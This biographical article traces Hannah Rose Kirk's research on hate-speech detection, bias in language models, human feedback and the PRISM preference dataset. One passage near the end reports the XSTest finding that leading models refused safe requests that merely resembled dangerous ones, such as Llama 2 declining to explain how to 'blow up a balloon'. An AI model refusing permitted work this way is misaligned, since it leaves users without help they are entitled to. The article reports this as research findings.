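# Hannah Rose Kirk: Her Career from the Oxford Internet Institute to the UK AI Security Institute

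## Who is Hannah Rose Kirk and how did she come to AI research?

Hannah Rose Kirk is a British-trained social data scientist who studies whose preferences AI systems follow and how those systems affect their users. She took her first degree in economics, spent two years in Beijing, and turned to AI research at the University of Oxford, where she led PRISM, a 2024 dataset on what 1,500 people wanted from chatbots. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Hannah Rose Kirk*, a profile from the third year of her doctorate, all her research addresses one question, "who decides how AI systems behave". She looks for answers in both technical work and AI governance, the rules and institutions that steer the technology. By her fourth year, according to a later profile from the institute, she was also a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

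### Language models, human feedback and alignment

A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce language. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a stretch of text, adjusting its internal numbers many billions of times to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore train it further, and much of this training relies on human feedback, which consists of people's ratings or comparisons of a model's answers. Typically, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to score any answer, and then train the LLM to write answers that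 score well. This is one way to pursue alignment, which means making an AI system act in line with human goals, preferences or values.

The definition of alignment leaves open which humans. In the usual method the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B. The scores that best fit those choices differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in A's favour. Developers then use that single number to train a model for everybody. The 40 people who preferred B narrowed the gap, but the training still pushes the model towards A for all users, including them. If all 100 raters came from one country or worked for one contractor, the scores reflect that group's preferences, however many other people use the chatbot.

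So the company that hires the raters, whoever writes their instructions, the engineer who chooses how to pool their answers, and the raters themselves all have a part in deciding. Developers also train models on written principles and on feedback from other AI systems, which changes who decides, but people still have to make the decisions. Some remedies are technical, such as scoring answers separately for different groups or users, and some are political, such as giving the public a vote on the principles, which is presumably why Kirk wants both kinds.

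### Economics, then two years in Beijing

Kirk came to AI research from economics rather than computer science. She studied economics at Trinity College, Cambridge, and graduated in 2018 with a double first, meaning first-class results in two sets of degree examinations. She then moved to China and in 2020 completed an MA with honours at Yenching Academy, a residential master's programme for Chinese and foreign graduates at Peking University. Grand Union DTP, the doctoral training partnership she joined on her return, lists the subject of the degree as economics and China studies. In a short first-person account, Oxford Sparks' *Hannah Rose Kirk*, she says she also worked at a think-tank in Beijing on eastern and western philosophical approaches to artificial intelligence.

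Kirk wrote her master's thesis on the Chinese internet. She studied which cultural and political influences shape its recommendation algorithms and content moderation, according to *Hannah Kirk*, a profile by DemTech, an Oxford research programme she later worked in. Recommendation algorithms pick and order the posts, videos or products each user sees, while content moderation removes or hides material that breaks a platform's rules or a country's laws. Together they determine much of what people see online, and users rarely have a say in either. In hindsight, the topic clearly resembles her later question about chatbots, but Kirk's own account does not connect the two.

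Alongside her thesis, Kirk worked on data-privacy legislation, China's AI strategy, and intercultural digital ethics, which compares how different traditions judge the same technology. In 2017 the Chinese government had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and much foreign commentary attributed Chinese technology policy to Chinese culture. In 2018, the year Kirk left Cambridge, the *South China Morning Post* published an article titled "Why privacy is an alien concept in Chinese culture". The crude version of this explanation is that Confucian thought sets the group above the individual, so the Chinese public does not mind surveillance and Chinese law does not prevent it.

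Kirk wrote about the Confucian explanation with K. Lee and C. Micallef in *The Nuances of Confucianism in Technology Policy* (2020), an article in the *International Journal of Politics, Culture, and Society*. The subtitle announces an inquiry into "the interaction between cultural and political systems" in Chinese digital ethics, and they considered the two together rather than treating Confucianism as a sufficient explanation. *Information Privacy in the US, EU and China* (2021), an essay comparing the three privacy regimes, cites the article as part of the literature on Confucian influence in digital ethics. It also cites the article, along with three other works, to support the point that collective welfare in China comes before any individual's, with the government in a paternal role as keeper of harmony and national security.

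Privacy is a good test of how much culture alone can explain, and the essay gives evidence for both sides. The cultural evidence includes the Confucian value of harmony and the language itself. In the late Qing dynasty, the word for "private", *si*, also came to mean selfishness, while *gong*, "public", suggested public-mindedness. Under an old theory of legitimacy, the Mandate of Heaven, a ruler keeps the right to rule by delivering stability and prosperity, and unrest is a sign that the ruler is losing it. A government that inherits this theory has reason to put security before privacy. A government that merely wants to stay in power has the same reason, as the essay concedes, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

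China's data laws fit the crude cultural story badly. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires citizens and institutions to help safeguard national security, which in practice can mean that companies hand over their users' data. The 2017 Cybersecurity Law makes companies store network data inside China and submit to government checks on request. Both laws fit the story, but a 2018 national specification, inspired by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, tells companies to limit the personal data they collect and not to extract consent by bundling services together. The specification is non-binding guidance on best practice and is weaker than the European rules on several points, but it is more comprehensive than the patchwork of laws that covers American companies.

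*Information Privacy in the US, EU and China* therefore ranks the three differently depending on whom citizens need protection from. The EU comes first in both rankings, while China protects privacy better than the United States against companies but worse against the state. If Chinese culture simply had no use for privacy, both kinds of protection should be weak. The essay gives a political and economic explanation instead. Beijing regards powerful, data-rich companies as a threat to its control and needs consumers to trust the digital economy, but limits on the state's own access to data would weaken surveillance. Kirk, Lee and Micallef did not propose this ranking or explanation, but both make a fair case for the kind of inquiry they had proposed, which asks what a government does with a tradition as well as what the tradition holds.

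By 2019, several comparisons of published AI principles from Europe, China and elsewhere had found very large overlaps. Nearly everyone endorses privacy, for example. Far fewer researchers had studied how differently people interpret the shared words. Two committees can endorse the same principle and build different systems from it. The same problem arises when a chatbot developer writes "be helpful and harmless" in the instructions to raters.

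### The Oxford Internet Institute

Kirk came back to Britain in 2020 for a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a University of Oxford department founded in 2001. The OII teaches and does research on the internet and other digital technology, and its people come from fields including law, sociology, philosophy and computer science. Kirk's course, the MSc in Social Data Science, ran from October 2020 to July 2021, and she passed with distinction. In September 2021 she began a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, in the same subject.

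Social data science is the use of large digital datasets and computational methods to answer questions about society. To measure how much abuse politicians receive across ten million online posts, for instance, a social data scientist has people label a few thousand as abusive or not, trains a program on the labels, and runs it on the rest. The job also involves deciding what counts as abuse. Labellers disagree about this, their disagreements may follow lines of age, politics or nationality, and the definition chosen affects the final count. The field was a natural place for Kirk, an economist who had spent two years on the politics of content moderation, to learn the technical skills. She writes in her Oxford Sparks account that the doctorate "cemented my interests in researching the societal applications of AI".

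The Economic and Social Research Council, the British public funder of social science, funded Kirk's doctorate through the Grand Union Doctoral Training Partnership, in which Oxford, the Open University and Brunel University train research students. The partnership lists Kirk in its 2020 cohort, under digital social science. That is a year before her DPhil began, which fits a common British arrangement in which one award covers a master's year and then the doctorate.

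Early in her time at Oxford, Kirk worked with DemTech, the OII's Programme on Democracy and Technology, which lists her as an alumna. The programme is known for research on computational propaganda, the use of automated accounts, algorithms and human organisers to spread misleading political material on social media. According to DemTech, Kirk worked on machine-learning techniques for detecting it. This is harder than detecting spam because a propaganda post may be word for word what a sincere citizen would write. The evidence often lies in how posts spread, such as many accounts posting the same message within minutes, rather than in the text. The programme's profile of her lists no publications from this work, so it matters in her career mainly as training.

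According to DemTech's profile, her research at the time also included auditing AI systems for fairness, accountability and transparency. Auditors in this sense test a system from outside by using it, so they don't need access to the company's code. For example, a researcher might enter sentences that are identical except for the nationality or sex of the person described, then measure whether the outputs differ. The method suits a social scientist's interest in who is disadvantaged.

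The subject of Kirk's doctorate changed. Her Grand Union profile describes it as the detection of online harms such as offensive memes and emoji-based hate speech, which she also worked on at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. By her third year, 2023–24, the Oxford Internet Institute described her research as centring on the role of "granular and diverse human feedback" in aligning LLMs. By her fourth, it had added threats to human autonomy from the social and psychological capabilities of the most advanced AI. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, early in her second year, very probably contributed to the change, but none of the profiles gives a reason. The change was smaller than it looks, because hate-speech detectors and chatbots both learn from people's judgements, and researchers working on either have to ask whose judgements those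 are.

### The people she works with

Kirk's papers have many authors, and five names matter most for what follows:

- Bertie Vidgen led online-safety research at the Alan Turing Institute and co-founded Rewire, a start-up that built AI tools for detecting online abuse.
- Scott Hale is a computational social scientist at the Oxford Internet Institute, and has also directed research at Meedan, a non-profit that builds technology for fact-checkers.
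- Paul Röttger is a departmental lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute; by his own account, Röttger co-founded Rewire in 2021, defended his Oxford thesis in May 2023 with Hale as one of the two examiners, and then worked as a postdoctoral researcher in Dirk Hovy's MilaNLP Lab.
- Chris Summerfield is a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford who has also served as a research director at AISI.
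- Iason Gabriel is a philosopher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who writes on the ethics of alignment.

During her doctorate, Kirk was also a visiting academic at New York University. She has collaborated on projects with Google, OpenAI and Meta AI. These companies hire raters, write the instructions and train the models, so she has worked with some of the people who currently decide how AI systems behave.

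## What did she do on online abuse and bias before 2024?

From 2021 to 2023, alongside her degrees at Oxford, Kirk mostly studied programs that detect online abuse. She was a data scientist in the Alan Turing Institute's online safety team, did research at the start-up Rewire, and led papers at the Oxford Artificial Intelligence Society, a student society. Her papers give only rough dates for these roles, since a paper can come out months after the work. She is listed with the Turing on papers first posted between August 2021 and July 2023, with Rewire on two from September 2022 and March 2023, and with the student society on several from February 2021 to June 2023. ActiveFence, an online-safety company, bought Rewire in March 2023.

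The Alan Turing Institute's online safety team is part of its public policy programme, and its work has close links to government. One of Kirk's co-authors there was on secondment from Ofcom, the communications regulator. In her Oxford Sparks account, Kirk describes her part as building "data-centric AI", which means improving a detector by improving the examples it learns from rather than redesigning the program.

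Vidgen and Röttger, who co-founded Rewire, were also affiliated with Oxford and the Turing, as was Hale. Röttger had already led the work on HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors, and Vidgen had led a project in which people wrote sentences to fool a detector, which produced better training data. Kirk's best-known paper of the period combines the two methods and applies them to emoji.

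### Hatemoji

After England lost the Euro 2020 football final, many people posted racist emoji online. An abuse detector trained mainly on words can miss such posts because an emoji replaces the word that would reveal the abuse. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) measured this weakness and then tried to fix it. They presented the work at a computational linguistics conference in 2022.

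They first studied how people use emoji to express hate. Over two weeks in April 2021, they searched Twitter for suspicious pairings of emoji and words, then sorted a sample of 3,295 tweets into types until no new type appeared. Together with earlier research, this gave them seven uses to test. For instance, an emoji may replace a threatening verb or the name of a group, or a cheerful emoji may end a hateful sentence. Kirk wrote sentence templates by hand for each use, and the team filled them with six groups: women, trans people, gay people, disabled people, Black people and Muslims, which produced 2,126 statements.

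"My new manager is a woman" is a neutral sentence, but adding a negative emoji makes it hateful. A crude detector could label the hateful version correctly by flagging every mention of women or every use of that emoji, so the team added 1,804 near-copies to catch such shortcuts. One changes "woman" to "cat-lover" and keeps the emoji. The result is rude, but it isn't hate speech under the United Nations definition the team used, which covers attacks on people for their religion, race, gender or other identity. Other near-copies use a positive emoji or remove the emoji. The full suite has 3,930 statements.

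The team ran the suite on Perspective, a widely used moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, and on an existing academic detector whose training data contained few emoji. Perspective flagged 98% of hateful statements that named a group in words, but only 14% of the same statements when an emoji replaced the name.

To repair the academic model, ten trained annotators tried to write realistic sentences with emoji that it would misclassify. Two other annotators checked each sentence, and an expert settled disagreements. The annotators then changed each sentence as little as possible to turn it from hateful to harmless or the reverse. After a week, the team retrained the model on the new examples, and the annotators tried again with the retrained version. Three rounds produced 5,912 examples. In the first round, the model misclassified more than 60% of the annotators' original sentences. That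 figure fell by 24 percentage points after the first retraining and by one more point after the second.

The table gives the share of test statements that each detector classified correctly.

| Test statements | Perspective | Academic model before | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,930 | 69% | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Emoji replaces the group's name | 14% | 33% | 83% | 83% |
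| Negative emoji follows a neutral sentence | 73% | 69% | 99% | 87% |

On the new emoji examples held back for testing, the model's F1 score rose from 0.49 to about 0.76. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed hate and false alarms. Almost all the gain came from the first round, with about 2,000 examples. The model's score on text-only hate barely changed, going from 0.847 to 0.844.

Part of the 99% probably came from the model reacting to the mention of a group, though. When the team removed the emoji and left only "My new manager is" followed by the name of a group, the model from that same round labelled just 45% of these harmless sentences correctly and flagged the rest as hate. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and propose more training data to address it. The test statements are also short, invented and in English, so a high score rules out particular faults but doesn't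 show that a detector would work on a real platform.

### Real memes and smaller datasets

Kirk had tested that gap between invented and real examples with fellow students. In 2020 Facebook had released a set of hateful memes for researchers to train detectors on. It was made by pairing images with captions, and each caption was also supplied as text. For *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) collected 2,840 memes from Pinterest, where software has to read the caption off the image and often makes mistakes. About 15% of these memes were only text and 7% were screenshots, forms largely missing from Facebook's set. The best detector that combined text and image scored an F1 of 0.50 on Facebook's memes and 0.38 on Pinterest's.

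One family of models, CLIP, did slightly better on the Pinterest memes than on Facebook's (0.57 against 0.56 for its best version). OpenAI had trained CLIP on some 400 million images and captions from the internet. The comparison is rough because the students labelled memes by search term, so a meme found under "offensive memes" counted as hateful whether or not it was hateful under Facebook's rules.

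Labelling by hand is more accurate, but it costs money and exposes annotators to abuse. In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) asked how few labels an abuse detector needs. They used active learning, in which the model's scores help determine which posts are labelled for training. The model starts with 20 labelled posts, scores the unlabelled ones, and selects the 50 closest to its dividing line between abuse and non-abuse. Annotators label those, the researchers retrain the model, and the cycle repeats.

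They simulated this on Wikipedia comments and tweets that already had labels, hiding each label until the model selected that post. For every dataset, they found a version of the method that needed only 170 labels to reach 90% of the best score from training on all 20,000. When 5% of the Wikipedia comments were abusive, training on the selected examples gave an F1 of 0.86, against 0.81 for the full set. The method tends to select the rare abusive posts, so the model trains on a more even mix of abusive and non-abusive posts.

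The reduction in harm to annotators is less certain, since the posts that are hardest for a model to classify may also be the most unpleasant or time-consuming for a person to judge. Each label and the choice of annotator also matter far more in a set of 170 labels than in a set of 20,000, which bears on Kirk's later work.

Using more varied training data can also reduce the amount needed. In *DoDo Learning*, Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023) labelled 28,000 tweets aimed at male and female footballers and members of parliament. A model trained on 3,000 tweets aimed at one of these four groups scored between 0.61 and 0.68 on tweets aimed at all of them. A model trained on the same number spread across the four groups scored 0.70, and quadrupling the data to 12,000 raised that only to 0.73. Models trained on tweets aimed at men did no worse on tweets aimed at women, and those trained on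 tweets aimed at women did slightly worse on tweets aimed at men. Performance fell much more when models moved between football and politics. Adding 125 examples from the new group usually brought a notable improvement, which is useful for a platform that wants to protect a new group of public figures.

### Bias papers with students

The Oxford AI Society papers also dealt with bias in models that write text or match it to images. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) examined the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2 was no longer the most advanced model, but people had downloaded the small version 526,000 times in May 2021 alone from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The students wanted to know what a non-expert would get from the default settings.

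They had GPT-2 complete sentences such as "The woman works as a ..." 396,000 times, varying the person's gender along with ethnicity, religion, sexuality, politics or name, and extracted the job titles. Eight jobs made up half the answers for women, compared with sixteen for men. Waitress made up 14% of the women's jobs. The five most common jobs covered 41% of the women in GPT-2's output, against 17% of women in the American labour force.

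The students then compared the share of women GPT-2 gave each job with the real share. After they adjusted for the make-up of the American workforce, the two were fairly close, and GPT-2's errors usually leaned towards equality. It overstated women's share by about 9 percentage points on average in jobs with few women, and understated it by 6.5 in jobs with many. So although GPT-2 gave women too narrow a range of jobs, it somewhat understated how unevenly men and women are spread across individual jobs. The students left open whether a model should copy the labour market or correct it, which is a choice about values.

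They tried to reduce bias in later papers. In *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter!*, Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, write job advertisements. Prompts that encouraged diversity did not significantly help, but training the model further on unbiased real advertisements could make its output less biased and more realistic. Kirk was the last-named author, usually the supervisor's position in this field.

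She was last author again on *VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023), a test for models that handle both images and text. It uses 690 photographs covering 23 occupations, with equal numbers of men and women, as judged by appearance, in each role. In one task, the model chooses between captions such as "the doctor and her patient" and "the doctor and his patient". When the two people appeared to be different genders, the models did little better than chance. In the other task, the model ranks photographs that fit a caption with "their", and most models ranked men higher. The students labelled the photographs themselves and acknowledged that their labels might not match how the people pictured would describe themselves.

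The models behind all these results are now outdated. The small version of GPT-2 had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, won 51.2% of its debates against experienced human debaters in *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), and newer models have already surpassed it.

### Who decides what is harmful?

Kirk faced a wave of misogynistic attacks on Twitter over *Bias Out-of-the-Box*. She mentions them in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022), a paper on protecting people who work with harmful text. NLP (natural language processing) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. The paper introduces HarmCheck, a checklist that researchers fill in and publish with their work. They state how they protected annotators and other staff, whether they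 warned readers at least a page before any harmful example, how they distinguished such examples from their own words, whether they corrected false claims, and how they protected the dignity and privacy of the people in the data. The checklist relies on researchers' goodwill, and Kirk and her co-authors did not want it treated as a compliance form.

In the same paper, Kirk and her co-authors ask "who decides what is harmful?", which is close to the question that all her research now addresses. They cite one study in which men and political conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did, and another in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic. They argue that the people targeted by harmful content should guide how it is defined.

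She put a version of this into practice at Rewire, with funding from Meta AI. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran a competition, *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, to detect sexism in 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Entrants had to classify whether a comment was sexist, then which of four categories it fell into, then which of eleven finer types. The best F1 scores on the three tasks were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.56. A detector that is good at flagging sexism can therefore be poor at identifying why a comment is sexist, which matters to a user who wants to appeal.

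Nineteen trained women labelled the comments, with three annotators for each comment. Kirk and her colleagues chose women to reduce hidden bias and to involve the people sexism harms. They also told the annotators to apply detailed guidelines instead of their own beliefs. These two decisions conflict, because the more closely annotators follow the guidelines, the less the labels depend on who the annotators are and the more they depend on who wrote the guidelines.

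Even with training and guidelines, the labels were not always right. When two of the authors reread 100 comments that all ten leading systems had got wrong, they decided that the annotators had mislabelled 24 of them, though nine of those were ambiguous. For *Hatemoji*, the team had reviewed every test statement its annotators disagreed about and replaced the ambiguous ones. This time Kirk and colleagues released each annotator's labels so that others could study the disagreements. They also warned that their annotators all lived in Britain and that their definition of sexism was largely Western: "Any classifiers built from our dataset will thus inherit our values". Kirk continued to study this problem in her work on chatbots, where developers also have to choose whose judgements a model learns from and what to do when those people disagree.

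## What did her doctoral research find about whose preferences shape chatbots?

When Kirk turned from hate speech to chatbots, she found that developers relied on very few raters. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), Kirk, Bean and colleagues reviewed 95 papers that used human feedback to steer language models, 50 of them on large language models. Most teams used fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate their models. Twenty people supplied 80% of the feedback in one Anthropic project, and five supplied half in one OpenAI project. The raters were overwhelmingly English-speaking crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Most lived in the United States, had master's degrees and were between 25 and 34. Only nine of the 50 papers documented their raters well.

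The papers also disagreed about what the raters were supposed to supply. "Preference" meant usefulness in some, taste in style in others, and a principle of behaviour in others still. This matters because users may mind a chatbot that works against their values much more than one with an irritating tone. Kirk and colleagues, who presented the review in Singapore in December 2023, set out five unresolved problems:

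1. People's preferences and values differ. Nearly everyone wants a "harmless" chatbot, but only because the word is vague enough for each person to give it their own meaning.
2. Researchers define preferences and values inconsistently, and often blur what one person likes with what is good for everyone.
3. Feedback is always incomplete. A model trained to respond safely to Holocaust denial won't necessarily handle claims that vaccines don't work.
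4. It is hard to turn "good" into a rating. Annotators often disagree even when they follow detailed guidelines.
5. Crowdworkers and social media users don't represent everyone who uses chatbots, so the results depend on who happens to do the rating.

### Should each user have their own chatbot?

One response to disagreement is to personalise chatbots instead of seeking a single set of preferences. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argued in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) that developers were already personalising chatbots by accident, for the handful of people who rated them. They called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". They expected companies to start adapting chatbots to individual users, as search engines and social media feeds already did, and wanted rules in place first. Their revised version, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, came out in *Nature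 Machine Intelligence* in April 2024, two months after OpenAI announced a memory feature for ChatGPT.

In an ordinary LLM, the probability of the next word depends only on the words so far:

p(next word | words so far).

Personalisation adds the user:

p(next word | words so far, user).

The model can learn about the user from ratings and stated wishes, or make inferences from how the user writes. Inference takes less effort from the user, but it makes profiling and invasions of privacy more likely. The table lists the benefits and risks in the 2024 version.

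| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| For the user | Quicker results; more useful answers; respect for the user's values; more control; empathy and companionship | Unpaid effort in giving feedback; dependence; reinforced biases; profiling; treating the model as human; loss of privacy |
| For society | Better service for marginalised groups; a wider range of values represented; more people involved in shaping models; higher productivity | Unequal access; polarisation; malicious use; job losses; environmental costs |

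Many of these benefits and risks come from the same feature. A chatbot that seems to understand its user may comfort a lonely person but also lead them to share secrets or become attached to it. People who speak a neglected dialect have a lot to gain from a chatbot that adapts to them, but they may also have to correct it the most. Cheap personalised tutoring could help poorer pupils catch up, or it could leave them with software while richer pupils keep human teachers.

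Kirk and her co-authors did not rank the risks by likelihood or severity, and some of their forecasts were imprecise. In 2023 they expected job losses mostly in minimum-wage and routine work. A year later they thought higher-income office jobs might be more exposed.

In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the 2024 article, Vidgen said personalised models "feel like an obvious win" but are a win only up to a point. The article proposes three levels of limits, and nobody may override a limit set at a higher level. The highest level is the law, which rules out content such as child abuse material and incitement to genocide for every user. Companies may then add their own rules. One developer might allow a chatbot with far-left or far-right views, while another permits only centrist ones. Users decide whatever remains, such as the style and reading level of the answers.

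In the 2023 version, the company that supplies the model must enforce the top level, while the company that builds an application on it may help set the middle one. An employer could therefore make a writing assistant follow its style guide, or require it to give several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis.

The middle level is the weak point. Most arguments about what a chatbot should say on politics or religion concern legal speech, so the proposal leaves them largely to the companies, whose power over chatbots was part of Kirk's original complaint. Kirk and her colleagues concede that the scheme depends on companies acting in good faith or regulators making them do so. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can also adapt an openly available model such as Meta's LLaMA and ignore the limits. Kirk and her colleagues did not settle which principles should decide whether the law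 or a company handles a given risk.

### PRISM

Kirk's largest doctoral project collected the evidence her review had found missing. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In Britain and the United States, the team set a quota of at least 300 people and matched each sample to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to keep the countries with the most Prolific users from dominating the sample. The research ran from 22 November to 22 December 2023, and participants took 70 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour.

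Participants began with a survey about their background and their use of LLMs, which 84% had used either directly or inside another product. They described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for an ideal chatbot, and used sliders to rate the importance of various qualities. Most wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, and these qualities averaged 86 to 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether a chatbot should reflect their values, with an average score of 54 and a wide spread on both sides.

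The team then asked each participant to hold six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something controversial in the participant's community or country. Up to four of the 21 LLMs answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, giving two answers at each later turn for the participant to rate. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

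A slider records how much better one answer is than another, which a choice between two answers can't do. But people use sliders differently, so one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 85. The team gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer. In her earlier competition on detecting sexism, Kirk had told annotators to set aside their own beliefs, but here she wanted to measure participants' beliefs.

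After each conversation, participants rated the reasons for their choice of model. These ratings only weakly matched what they had called important in the survey. The topics, the models or the design of the task may explain some of the gap. Still, a developer who writes principles from an opinion survey and one who trains on ratings could build different chatbots for the same people.

### Different raters, different winners

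Before comparing the models, Kirk and colleagues checked whether different groups asked about different things. A model might score badly with men, for example, only because men asked about subjects it handled poorly. Software sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics. After the team controlled for conversation type, 11% of the possible links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

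The groups still raised many of the same topics. Of the small clusters of very similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People who asked the same question also disagreed about the answers, so differences in topic do not fully explain the differences in ratings.

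To rank the models, the team used the opening messages from 6,669 conversations by 1,246 people, with equal numbers of each conversation type. They treated the ratings as contests between pairs of models. A model's score is the share of time someone would spend at it if they kept moving between models and were more likely to move to a model the more often it beat their current one. A win against a strong model therefore counts for more than a win against a weak one.

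The models' ranking depended on who rated them and on the type of conversation. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. Meta's Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, while Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, rose seven among those in Africa. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in free conversations, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

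OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, while Zephyr did significantly better. Arena visitors ask for more help with programming and other tasks, which may explain part of the difference. PRISM's participants also preferred longer answers and numbered lists, and marked down refusals and, to a lesser degree, phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

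Some of the regional changes may be chance. When the team drew random groups of 100 participants, the results were so noisy that the top ten models scored roughly the same. The British and American quotas left at most about 900 people for the rest of the world, so a rise of seven places in Africa is only suggestive. The same noise makes results less reliable for developers who relied on fewer than 100 raters.

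A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the choice of raters matters. The team used the British and American samples to simulate groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, with each group picking one model for everybody. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider population rated lower. In the American sample, groups of 100 men also made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people made better choices than mixed groups for the population as a whole but worse ones for people who were not white, a loss that a developer looking only at average satisfaction would miss.

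Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't expect a single LLM to satisfy everyone's preferences. Even the most popular model in the American sample won only 45% of the time when it appeared with other models, compared with the 25% expected by chance among four models. The 45% figure probably overstates lasting disagreement between people, since the same person may prefer one model on cooking and another on politics, and any model sometimes gives a poor answer.

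In Kirk and Hale's (2024) article on the project, *How we can better align Large Language Models with diverse humans*, Vidgen suggests that people should ask of a model "Who has it been aligned to?" rather than whether it is aligned. By then the team was also using the conversations to train models further, with support from Microsoft.

PRISM answers Vidgen's question for a limited group of people. As Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, all the participants spoke English and did paid tasks online, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Letting them choose their own topics made the conversations more natural but controlled comparisons harder. Each person also rated the answers alone, and might have reached different conclusions after discussing them in a group. The team told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so the rankings may not hold for longer answers. All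 21 models are now old, although the team included so many partly to keep the data useful as models changed.

A larger sample also wouldn't solve the problem that people can prefer things that are bad for them. Some participants wanted chatbots that seemed human, though there is evidence that this can do harm, and Kirk later worked on this problem at AISI. She and her co-authors also call the participation in PRISM "thin", because the people who give feedback rarely share in the profits from the models they improve.

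### Refusals and political opinions

PRISM's participants disliked refusals, and some refusals are unjustified. Röttger led a project with Kirk and others on models that refuse safe requests because they look like dangerous ones. The resulting test questions, *XSTest* (2023), showed that several of the best models of the time often did this. One version of Meta's Llama 2 called questions about how to "blow up a balloon" or "smash a ball" meaningless and did not answer them.

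The team attributed the fault to models overreacting to particular words. Kirk had designed the near-copies in *Hatemoji* to catch a similar shortcut. Developers can change the behaviour with a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, but in the team's tests no system prompt reliably kept a model safe without also making it refuse harmless requests.

Röttger and Kirk also worked on how researchers measure a model's opinions. Many researchers use the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on two scales, from left to right on economics and from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier studies and found that most had forced the model to choose one of the test's fixed answers, although ordinary users rarely ask for opinions that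 way.

They then varied the conditions. Models gave substantively different answers when not forced to choose, and their answers also changed with the method of forcing and the wording of the statements. The answers changed again when models could respond at length, as they would to a real user. A position on the compass may therefore reflect the researcher's instructions as much as any stable leaning in the model.

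Researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites earlier evidence that models lean in the same direction on several questionnaires. This is a reasonable case for comparing models under identical conditions, but it doesn't fully answer Röttger and colleagues, since several questionnaires with fixed answer choices could all mislead in the same way. The paper limits its conclusions to the test and does not extend them to open-ended political reasoning.

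### Languages and cultures

PRISM covered many countries but only one language, which left open whether models that speak more languages also reflect more cultures. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), which Kirk co-wrote, compared answers from Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's models with the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Because people within a country disagree, the study compared the whole spread of answers instead of one typical answer per country. More capable models matched the survey better in some languages, such as Portuguese, but showed no consistent pattern in others, so better language skills don't guarantee a better match with the values of the people who speak the language.

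*MSQA* (2026) tested the cultural knowledge of 21 leading LLMs with 1,064 questions written natively in 11 language groups. It found that models with strong language skills could still do much worse on local culture. This supports the 2025 result only indirectly, because knowing facts about a culture is different from sharing its values.

Kirk also worked on LINGOLY, a reasoning test led by Andrew Bean, her co-author on the 2023 review. According to *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025), LINGOLY contains 1,133 problems from 90 puzzles set for the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Models from 2024 beat humans on several types of puzzle but still struggled with unfamiliar, multi-step problems they could not have memorised.

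### Awards, funding and the doctorate

PRISM won a Best Paper Award in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, the main conference in computational linguistics.

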